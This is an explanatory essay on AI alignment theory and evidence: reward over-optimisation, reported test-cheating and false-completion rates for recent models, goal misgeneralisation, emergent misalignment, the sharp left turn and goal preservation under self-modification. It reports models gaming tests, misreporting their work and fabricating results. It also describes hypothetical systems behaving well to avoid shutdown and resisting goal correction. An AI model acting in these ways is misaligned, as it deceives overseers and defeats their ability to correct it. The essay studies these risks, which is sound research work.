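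The loss is smaller when one of the conditions fails. If the robot keeps everything the goal omits at present levels, any gain on the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to build, because the robot has to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The person can also replace the goal at regular intervals, each time naming the things that matter most then. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this gives steady improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person replaces the goal. With both safeguards, the process converges on the best possible outcome.

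Self-improvement makes the second safeguard harder to rely on. A system that gets faster can change more between two interventions, so people have to intervene more often to keep the guarantee. The guarantee also depends on the system letting people change its goal, and a system pursuing its current goal may have reason to stop them.

### Over-optimisation in language models

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall of true value in an experiment. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It had six billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the better one in each. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, used them to improve a language model's answers, and checked the results against the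 gold model.

In one method, best-of-n, the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The more answers it can choose from, the further its choices move from what the language model would normally say. Gao and colleagues measured this distance as *d*, the square root of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. They found that the gold score *R*, set to zero for the original language model, followed a simple curve:

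R = d(a − bd)

The constant *a* is the rate at which real quality rises at first, and *b* determines how quickly the proxy's faults cancel that gain. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, *R* is 0.9 at *d* = 1 and peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5. At *d* = 10 it is back to zero, so the selected answers are no better than the original ones, and beyond that point they are worse.

These values only illustrate the shape. Reaching *d* = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per question, but the experiment stopped at 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. The real gold scores began to fall within that range. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. That is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

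The formula for normal errors cannot produce a downturn, so either the errors followed some other distribution or the proxy was failing in another way. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was that the reward model was scoring answers unlike any in its training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping.

They found that larger reward models with more training data were more resistant to over-optimization. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the gap between proxy and gold scores, and quality peaked at almost the same distance. But they compared only two sizes of a model from the GPT-3 generation, and they didn't think any model in the experiment could manipulate its reward model on purpose. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

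*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Quality rose and then fell, following the curve with log *d* in place of the second *d* that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so more capability helped in that respect.

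### How often recent models cheat

For a coding agent, passing the tests is a proxy for writing a program that works. Developers can measure how strongly a model pursues that proxy by giving it a task whose tests it can't pass without cheating. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two results of this kind. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished the task. The figures measure different behaviours, so they don't show which model is more honest.

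Bowkis and colleagues say that such behaviour appears to get worse on harder tasks. That is a claim about the task, and it doesn't follow that more capable models cheat more when the task stays the same. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* gives the results for five Anthropic models on the impossible tasks, with and without an instruction not to cheat:

| Model | Told not to cheat | No instruction | Difference in percentage points |
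|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 12.5% | 45% | 32.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 25% | 45% | 20 |
| Mythos Preview | 20% | 37.5% | 17.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27.5% | 40% | 12.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | 45% | 7.5 |

The rates do not rise with capability. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate without the instruction, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model at its release in April 2026. Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per model. If there were only 40, the difference between 45% and 37.5% could easily be chance. Opus 4.7's fall from 45% to 12.5% is too large for that, so a simple instruction made a real difference.

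Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always reduce cheating. *Reward Hacking* reports that on impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated in 24.0% of cases with a neutral prompt and in 31.6% when told not to. Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the same change in prompt. Comparisons with older models need some care, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 at first contained incorrect figures for its impossible tasks.

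OpenAI's models moved the other way. The 29% for GPT-5.5 comes from the evaluation group Apollo Research, and *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* gives 7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. Examples included making up research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. OpenAI partly blamed overeagerness to finish the task.

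One in 400 is far below the rates on impossible tasks, as expected when most tasks have an honest solution. But at that rate, a model that does thousands of tasks a day would still do something objectionable several times a day. The cheating also makes the model harder to evaluate. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* gives two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 hours and 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the cheating.

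A model's tendency to pursue the proxy can rise or fall from one version to the next, and training and instructions both seem to affect it. Its ability to exploit the proxy should grow with its general ability, because finding a flaw in a test is a programming skill. An assessor should plan for any remaining cheating to be harder to catch, but shouldn't assume that each new version will cheat more often. The assessor should also expect people to give stronger models harder tasks, where honest success is rarer.

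### Systems that do not maximise a written goal

A fair objection is that today's language models aren't like the genie, because they have no written utility function. A model that cheats on a test may just have learned a bad habit. Muehlhauser and Helm similarly limit their argument to future systems whose goal is a utility function over states of the world, and they exclude the reinforcement-learning agents of their day. The prediction of trillions of tiny minds therefore applies to proposals that write down such a goal. For a system that learns its goal, an assessor first has to find out what it learned, which is the question in an old dispute about an AI trained on smiling faces.

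The results about selection need much weaker assumptions. In best-of-n, the language model writes its answers as usual, without trying to get a high score, and the selection happens afterwards. Quality still falls if the selection goes too far. Kwa and colleagues note that their result for plans above a threshold could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. Settling for "good enough" therefore protects people only if the standard is modest. An agent that accepts any plan in the better half will mostly choose sound ones, but if the standard is so high that only plans relying on a bug can meet it, the agent will choose one of those.

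In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad only if the system optimizes the proxy as far as it can, so that result is harder to apply to systems that stop short. The recommender in the table would have helped its users if it had stopped partway. For such systems, the theorem is still a warning that, when resources are scarce, raising the score tends to reduce whatever the goal omits.

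People can also do the maximising themselves. A developer who tests many candidate successors and keeps the one with the highest score is running best-of-n on whole AI systems. If each winner writes the candidates for the next round, the effects of selection accumulate over the generations, even though no version tried to raise its score. The city did this when it accepted whichever traffic software gave the shortest waiting time in simulation. It would have needed a second measure, one not used to choose the winner, to notice the problem, such as how many people still got to work.

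## Projecting a learned goal into new situations

Most current AI systems get their goals from training, so an assessor has no written goal to take literally. Suppose the city drops its rule about waiting times and trains the traffic software on examples instead. Engineers rate 1,000 past days as good or bad, and the software learns to produce days like the good ones. On every good day, journeys were short and the cameras at the main junctions showed short queues. The software could have learned to aim for either. Both goals fit all 1,000 ratings, and they give the same results as long as the software controls only the lights. Once it can close roads, it could shorten the queues on camera by pushing cars into side streets without cameras, which would make journeys longer.

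Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its makers did not intend, even though that goal fits everything they showed it. This can happen even if the engineers rated every day correctly. Further ratings help only if they cover situations where the possible goals would lead to different actions.

Many goals can fit the same data even in a tiny problem. If ten yes-or-no facts describe a day, there are 1,024 kinds of day. If engineers rate 1,000 of them as good or bad, 24 remain unrated. Each of those could be either, so 2²⁴ rules (nearly 17 million) fit every rating. Which one the software learns depends on the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit equally well. An assessor therefore has to know something about the learning method as well as the data to project a learned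 goal into new situations.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving intelligent machines emotions instead of laws, starting with unconditional love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness and use the predictions as values.

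Yudkowsky quoted this in a 2006 draft chapter and asked whether such a machine, if it had the power, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He added a story about the US Army, which he expanded in a 2008 blog post, *Magical Categories*. In the story, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of trees alone. The network correctly sorted 100 more photos they had held back, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photos had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source and said the story might not be true, so it illustrates the problem but is not evidence for it.

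The two men argued about the chapter in June 2006, in public emails headed *Re: Two draft papers*. Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of neural network. He also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a system that recognised human expressions better than humans do, and that tiny smiley faces would not fool it. Finally, he said he had already replaced the idea in a 2004 paper, because fixed recognition seemed unsafe in a changing world. In the new design, one set of learning processes would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, rewarded by those humans' agreement. Another set would learn how to act, rewarded by human happiness.

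Yudkowsky replied that nothing would be fooled, because the system contains no separate part that reviews the learned rule and rejects it if it seems silly. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. A network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photos, would also have learned to detect the weather. In a second email, Yudkowsky distinguished telling two things apart from classifying them as people would like. Any superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley face from a smiling human. But if its training data contained only smiles, dogs, cats, boats and cars, the data would not determine whether the smiley face belonged with the smiles.

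Hibbard called the scenario inconsistent because it required a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human. He argued that people broadly agree on what counts as a human and depend on that agreement to understand each other. He thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with their classifications. He accepted that permanent friendliness was impossible to prove and claimed only that his newer design was more likely to be friendly.

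That "if" is the weak point in Hibbard's argument. Agreement is another category the machine has to learn from examples, so the same problem applies. Yudkowsky had already suggested tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as the new version of the smiley faces. *Magical Categories* makes the same objection to the 2004 design, arguing that the machine would mass-produce things that, by its own standards, resemble programmers saying yes.

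The post also explains that people find it obvious to exclude the molecular smiley face because they know what they want the machine to do, which the photos don't show. Someone sorting artworks might well say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. New technology can also create cases that no old example covers. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off life support is murder, because nobody was on life support then.

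But Yudkowsky showed only that the data permit the bad rule, not that any particular learning method would learn it, and Hibbard could fairly ask him to show that. A learned concept also doesn't have to match the human one everywhere. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that image models make mistakes no human would make, yet may be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike their training data. The same might be true of an AI with strange motivations, though the essay calls it extremely dangerous to depend on this with AI systems smarter than people. A projection therefore has to consider whether the system can reach situations where its concept and the human one differ, and greater power lets it reach more of them.

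### Knowing what people want and acting on it

The dispute mixes the prediction that the system will never learn the human concept with the prediction that it will learn the concept well but pursue something else. In the second case, the system could explain why people would hate a galaxy of smiley faces and still build one. People can test the first prediction by asking the system questions, but the only evidence about the second is what the system does when it is free to do otherwise.

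*Magical Categories* mostly makes the first prediction. It describes Friendly AI as a problem of communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data can fully mark out. Language models have since learned a great deal about those boundaries. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should therefore consider alignment somewhat easier than they had before.

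Barnett separates understanding human values from what he calls value identification, because an AI might understand people's values but lie about them or stay silent. Value identification is solved when people can consult something to learn how good an outcome is, about as reliably as they could by asking an ordinary person. He thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was close to this because it answered moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant. He did not claim that it cared about human values.

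Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Nate Soares to show that the institute had expected this part to be hard. Soares called the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at tasks like that. He also quotes Rob Bensinger, another researcher at the institute, who admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early.

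The usual reply is that "the genie knows, but doesn't care", which is the title of an essay by Bensinger. He asks why programmers can't tell an early AI to adopt friendly values once it is intelligent enough to understand what they are. He answers that programmers have to write this instruction in code, using their own imperfect understanding, and that this code still determines what the system pursues after it perfectly understands what they meant. Barnett points out that this genie obeys its objective too exactly and ignores what its makers meant. Bensinger is therefore assuming that the objective is badly specified, which is the problem Barnett thinks language models have reduced.

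Yudkowsky replied under the post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. He said that human values are complicated, so the system's preferences have to contain a lot of detail, and that being able to predict people's answers does not put that detail into its preferences. Another reply compared consulting GPT-4 to phoning a stranger and asking what is good, which is easy to do but doesn't make the caller follow the advice. Someone objected that a stranger knows little about the decision, whereas developers might build a language model's understanding directly into the system that decides.

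Barnett seems right about ordinary cases. Today's models can distinguish a molecular smiley face from a happy person, as Hibbard said a sufficiently intelligent machine would. But a model's rating of an outcome is still a proxy for how good the outcome is. A powerful system that searches for the highest-rated outcome may therefore find one that the model overrates, as happened with best-of-n selection. Even if the ratings are reliable, designers still have to make the system act on them.

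### Emergent misalignment

Recent experiments have tested how broadly language models generalize from narrow training examples. Betley and colleagues took OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model and trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on nothing but insecure computer code. It then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a quick way to make money and advocating the eradication of humanity. The training examples fitted a narrow rule about writing bad code, but the model learned something much broader, a result researchers call emergent misalignment.

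Other teams have produced it with bad advice and with training examples that look harmless one by one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) also cites two studies from 2025 in which it came from reward hacking, where a model learns during training to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. One of these studies used the kind of reinforcement learning used to train real products. A model that learns to cheat on tests may therefore also become misaligned in other situations.

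Domingues and colleagues ran a larger, controlled comparison. They fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and anti-human sentiment. They left out any item on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on insecure code was not scored on writing malware. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. Two other AI models scored the responses from 0 to 100, and coherent responses that scored below 30 counted as misaligned.

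The controls showed almost no emergent misalignment, so the bad answers in the training data caused the change, not the prompts or fine-tuning itself. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave very differently. Earlier work had found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave directly harmful recommendations. An assessor can't tell from the overall rate alone what a model would do with more power. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so their results don't show how much the outcome varies between runs.

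In theory, the same narrow data could also produce a model that behaves well everywhere else. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a model by varying the learning schedule of a single narrow fine-tuning. They found no strong case of a run that fitted the training data equally well and was better aligned overall. They could also use the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it reads a prompt), recorded before the narrow training, to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. So which of the fitting rules a model learns does not seem to be random, and assessors may be able to predict some of what it learns. That is much better than counting 17 million possibilities, although the predictions cover answers to chat questions and not what a system would do with new powers.

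Another experiment, described in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), bears on whether a misbehaving model has lost the relevant concept. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. As the fine-tuned model wrote, they used two methods, StTP and StMP, to push its activations in a direction associated with honesty, which they had found in the original model's activations.

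| Model | Misaligned answers | Mean alignment score | Score on an honesty benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After the financial data | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| With StTP steering | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| With StMP steering | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

A direction taken from the original model raised honesty above its starting level. It should not have helped if the financial data had scrambled the model's representation of honesty, so the representation had survived while the behaviour changed. This looks more like the genie that knows than the machine that never learned. But at least a fifth of the answers were still misaligned, and honesty is only one of the things people want.

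### The sharp left turn

These are small changes to models that people can still test. Soares predicts a much larger failure, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that an AI will at some point become good at fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and good enough to threaten the world. He expects its abilities to carry over to the new situations, but not its alignment. He says this does not require recursive self-improvement, because humans far outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

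His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, and it produced apes that ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Those drives spread their genes well in the environment where they evolved. Humans later became able to understand genetic fitness, but instead of eating and having children purely to increase it, they invented condoms. Their abilities generalised to building rockets and cities, but their behaviour no longer matched what selection had favoured.

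Soares also gives a reason that does not depend on evolution. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because a system that reasons badly fails at almost everything. A system with the wrong goal can reason just as well as one with the right goal, so success at hard tasks does not correct the goal. Improvement may even undo earlier safety training. An AI that has learned to let people switch it off may realize that being switched off would prevent it from reaching its goal, whatever that goal is.

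Quintin Pope rejects the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that human abilities grew rapidly because culture relieved a bottleneck that AI development does not have. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, but for most of history nearly all of that learning was lost when the person died. Once culture passed on even one ten-thousandth of it, human knowledge could grow about 100,000 times faster than evolution had allowed. AI developers do not train billions of short-lived learners and throw away what each one learned, so they cannot get a similar speedup by starting to preserve it.

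He makes a similar objection to the condom example. Each person today learns from scratch in the world they are born into, from rewards that are not defined in terms of genetic fitness. They are not ancient humans who were moved to a new environment after their training ended. A fair comparison would be two AI systems trained on different data, and nobody would be surprised if they behaved differently.

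Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast, either through AI doing AI research or through AI collecting and refining its own training data. He expects alignment methods to keep working if AI does the research. He lists eight such methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability. Pairing each method with each advance gives 88 combinations, and he expects none to clash catastrophically. He recommends testing this by picking pairs at random. He considers self-refined data riskier, since models get most of their values from their data and repeated refinement could shift those values away from human ones.

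*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that being able to explain one development in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether. It argues that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. A commenter on Pope's essay added that passing on knowledge does not obviously explain humans' second leap, to farming and the complex societies that followed.

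Pope's case against the analogy is strong on suddenness. Evolution worked so differently from an AI laboratory that one species' rise is little evidence of how abruptly AI will improve. But he does not rebut Soares's other reason, that success corrects false beliefs and leaves goals unchanged. That reason involves no particular date or speed, and it could apply to a gradual process. Pope's 88 pairs are all advances that people made on systems they could still supervise. They are better evidence that alignment methods will carry over to the next few generations than that they will hold in the limit. Pope's own argument is a reason for extra caution about a proposal that lets the system choose its successors' training data.

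### Good behaviour while weak

*Magical Categories* ends with a version of Hibbard's machine that has learned exactly which human expressions count as smiles. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles and copy them. Nobody corrects this goal early on because the machine does nothing to reveal it. Yudkowsky had made the same point in his emails, saying that by the time the programmers frowned, their frowns would count for little against a vast number of smiley faces.

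A commenter on the post noticed that such a machine might also behave well on purpose. Pleasing its programmers would produce very few smiles compared with the number it could make later. If the machine understood this, it would behave well mainly to keep the programmers from changing or stopping it. An ability to recognise tests would make it easier to keep a clean record.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can measure how much a clean record should raise confidence that a system learned the right goal. Suppose an assessor thinks the system is equally likely to have learned the right goal or a wrong one. A system with the right goal has a 99% chance of getting through a year without a serious incident. One with a wrong goal has a 95% chance, because it has few opportunities to gain by misbehaving. After a clean year, the probability that the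 goal is right is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or 51%. Now suppose the assessor instead runs a test in which a system with the wrong goal would gain by misbehaving. That system has only a 20% chance of passing, while one with the right goal still has a 99% chance. A pass raises the probability that the goal is right from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.20), or 83%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a year of routine work can be weaker evidence than one test in which the two goals lead to different behavior.

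Soares applies this to moral questions. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that decides alignment was easy after training an AI to follow instructions in games, accept being switched off and answer moral dilemmas correctly. He says in advance that he would not count such answers as evidence against his view, because a capable system learns to answer moral questions the way it learns to answer any others. He admits this is inconvenient, since sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late. He names a few things that could change his mind, such as a technical understanding of intelligence, or AI passing certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't say exactly which levels.

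That makes his prediction hard to test now, and an assessor should not treat the lack of contrary evidence as support for it. The emergent misalignment results are more useful because they show good behaviour failing to generalise in models that people can examine. But Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some attempted cures hid the misalignment, so the models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when a particular context triggered it.

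### Whether errors point towards one goal

The smiley faces and the sharp left turn both assume that a powerful system will pursue one wrong goal consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tests a rival idea, that more intelligent systems fail in less consistent ways. It splits a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, bias is a tendency to choose the same wrong answer every time, and variance is a tendency to switch between answers. A model's incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. Failures from bias would look like the steady pursuit of a wrong objective, while failures from variance would look more like industrial accidents.

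In an artificial test environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger. This can happen even when larger models make fewer errors. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.02 and 0.06. Both bias and variance fall, so total error drops from 0.40 to 0.08, but incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 25% to 75%.

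If that pattern holds for real systems, assessors should expect more accidents and fewer single-minded plots than the classic stories suggest. But bias shows up only where the tester knows the right answer and the wrong goal leads to a different answer. Traffic software that aims for short queues on camera would show no bias on the 1,000 rated days. An assessor can look for bias by putting the software through the same new situation many times, such as letting it close roads in a simulation, and measuring journey times. If it sends cars into the side streets on nearly every run, it has probably learned the wrong goal. If it does so only occasionally, and makes different mistakes on other runs, the system is unreliable and the city needs safeguards against accidents.

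## Proving that a goal survives self-modification

Knowing a system's goal, whether written or learned, isn't enough if the system can rewrite that goal along with the rest of its code. Theorists have tried to prove that certain agents would leave their goals unchanged. To show that a chain of successors stays safe, one must show that every safe system produces another safe one, and such a proof would supply that missing step. Yudkowsky wanted this kind of guarantee when he wrote about a billion modifications in a row.

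### Why an agent would protect its goal

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would try to keep its goal, because an agent can judge a proposed new goal only by the goal it already has. In an example from *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), a malicious arsonist suggests to a book-loving agent that it should want to burn books. The agent predicts that it would burn them if it adopted the new goal, which is terrible by its current goal, so it refuses. Omohundro calls this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

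He expected the same reasoning to make systems cautious. Faster code helps an agent for the rest of its existence, but a change that subtly alters its goal does damage for just as long. The agent therefore has reason to study itself before changing anything. If its designers buried the goal in a complicated algorithm, the agent also has reason to write it out clearly, so that later versions will pursue the same goal.

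All of this applies equally to a bad goal, so goal preservation is desirable only if the goal was right before the agent became able to defend it. Traffic software that had learned to aim for queues that look short on camera would protect that goal too, even against engineers who had noticed the mistake. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that resists having checkers added to its goal because it would then play less chess.

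An agent sometimes has reason to change its goal. It might add a desire for revenge and show this to a rival, because a credible threat of retaliation can prevent an attack. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up part of its goal to avoid destruction. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* treats such cases as rare and artificial, though these bargains might be less rare in a world with many competing AI systems. In each case the agent accepts the new goal because doing so serves the old one. The argument therefore implies that an agent will change its goal only when the change serves its present goal, which is a weaker claim than that it will never change its goal.

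### Three ways of valuing the future

Hibbard, who had proposed the machines that learn from smiles, gave an early proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent that looks ahead in this way will not modify its utility function. His proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) drops that assumption and also shows how the argument fails for agents that value the future differently.

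In their model, an agent chooses an ordinary action at each step, along with the policy (its rule for choosing actions) or the utility function it will use at the next step. It can make any modification at any time. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score.

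Suppose the agent plays one game per step and wins half of them, scoring 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It values each step at 90% of the one before, so scoring 1 at every step would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it gives itself the new utility function, it will stop caring which moves it makes and win only one game in ten from the next step on.

| Agent | Goal it uses to score the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching |
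|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present one | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent switches because it wants its future self to score the situation highly, and the new function always gives a high score. Everitt and colleagues proved that this switch is optimal for such an agent in every situation. Afterwards, the agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its score, which could make it hard to stop.

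The ignorant agent judges by the right goal but sees no difference between the options, because it assumes it will keep choosing moves as it does now, whatever it does to itself. It might therefore switch by accident, or damage its own hardware without expecting any harm.

The realistic agent keeps its goal because it calculates that switching would give it the usual 0.5 from the present game and then 0.1 per game, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Everitt and colleagues proved that if the agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original goal in every situation it reaches. The designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification.

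Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", since the agent by definition chooses whatever scores best on its original goal. The failures of the hedonistic and ignorant agents are more informative because designers could build either one by accident. Everitt and colleagues see the hedonistic incentive in agents that optimise their immediate utility at each step, as in reinforcement learning. Designers who assume that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself typically produce an ignorant agent.

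Even the realistic agent can go wrong in ways the theorem doesn't cover. It might leave its utility function alone but alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. If the designers intended it to learn its goal gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning, because a later change of goal looks bad by its current goal. The theorem also applies to mistaken goals as well as good ones, so an agent with a mistaken goal resists correction.

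### An agent that makes small mistakes

Everitt and colleagues' theorem requires a perfect optimiser, which no real system will be. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) showed that an almost perfect optimiser might be much less safe than a perfect one.

They consider an agent whose choices can fall short of the best available value by a small amount ε. With a discount factor γ (0.9 in the chess example), the worst loss that self-modification can cause in the value still to come at step *t* is:

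loss = min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

The second term is the most the agent can lose, which is 10 in the chess example. If ε is 0.01, a thousandth of that total, the possible loss is about 0.08 after 20 steps and about 1 after 44. After 66 steps it reaches 10, so the agent may by then be doing nothing of value.

Discounting causes this. A loss of 10 that begins in 66 steps counts for 10 × 0.9⁶⁶ today, which is slightly less than 0.01, so a modification that ruins everything from then on is within the agent's margin of error. An agent that gives more weight to the future is safer for longer. With γ at 0.99 and an error that is still a thousandth of the total, a complete loss must be about 690 steps away to fall within that margin. Discounting doesn't reduce the harm to people alive at step 66.

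Tětek and colleagues found no such growth when the agent optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge. If its utility function is off by at most ε at each step, it can lose up to 2ε / (1 − γ), however long it runs. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. This bound is reassuring for proposals with imperfect goals only if the error is small in every possible situation. The goals that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied leave out some things that people value, so they can be badly wrong once a system optimises them far enough.

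The exponential result describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would deteriorate this much. They assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it from outside. Their theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to restore the original policy. Wherever the original agent would still choose within ε of the best, this loses at most ε and may recover far more. A proposal that lets people restore the first version has a defence that the worst case leaves out, provided that version can still cope with the world as it is by then.

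### The Löbian obstacle

The realistic agent has to know how well its future self would act. It can't predict every decision of a more intelligent future self, because if it could, it would already be as intelligent. It therefore needs a general reason to trust that future self. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses the name Vingean principle, taken from earlier work, for the requirement that a theory of self-modification allow for such trust.

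Mathematical proof seems a natural source of such trust, because one can accept a proof without being able to find it. In a 2013 draft, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Herreshoff studied agents that rely on proofs. An agent "tiles" if it will approve building very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like repeating floor tiles. The simplest design fails because of a theorem in logic.

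Suppose the traffic software acts only when it has found a proof, in a formal system *T*, that an action is safe. *T* is a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The software wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule, and it reasons as follows:

1. The successor will act only on proofs in *T* that its actions are safe.
2. So for anything the successor does, *T* proves that the action is safe.
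3. If *T* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
4. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The third step is the difficult one. The software does all its reasoning in *T*, so it must prove that step in *T*, and for actions that nobody has examined yet. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes trust in this setting as a proof that whatever later agents conclude will be true.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, limits when *T* can prove a trust statement of the form "if *T* proves φ, then φ". For any statement φ, *T* can prove this only if it also proves φ itself. The proof starts by assuming that *T* proves the trust statement for φ. It then constructs a second statement, ψ, that is equivalent within *T* to "if *T* proves ψ, then φ".

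1. Suppose *T* proves ψ. Checking a proof is mechanical, so *T* also proves that it proves ψ. Put together with what ψ means, this gives a proof of φ.
2. *T* can follow that argument itself. So *T* proves "if *T* proves ψ, then *T* proves φ".
3. Adding the trust statement gives "if *T* proves ψ, then φ". But that is equivalent to ψ, so *T* has now proved ψ.
4. By the first step, *T* proves φ.

If *T* could prove that all its conclusions are true, it could prove the trust statement for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system can therefore prove the trust statement only for conclusions it can already prove. Suppose the successor might one day raise a toll. Unless *T* itself proves the toll safe, the software can't show that a proof of the toll's safety would be reliable. The software therefore has no general reason to trust a successor with decisions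 that the software hasn't worked through.

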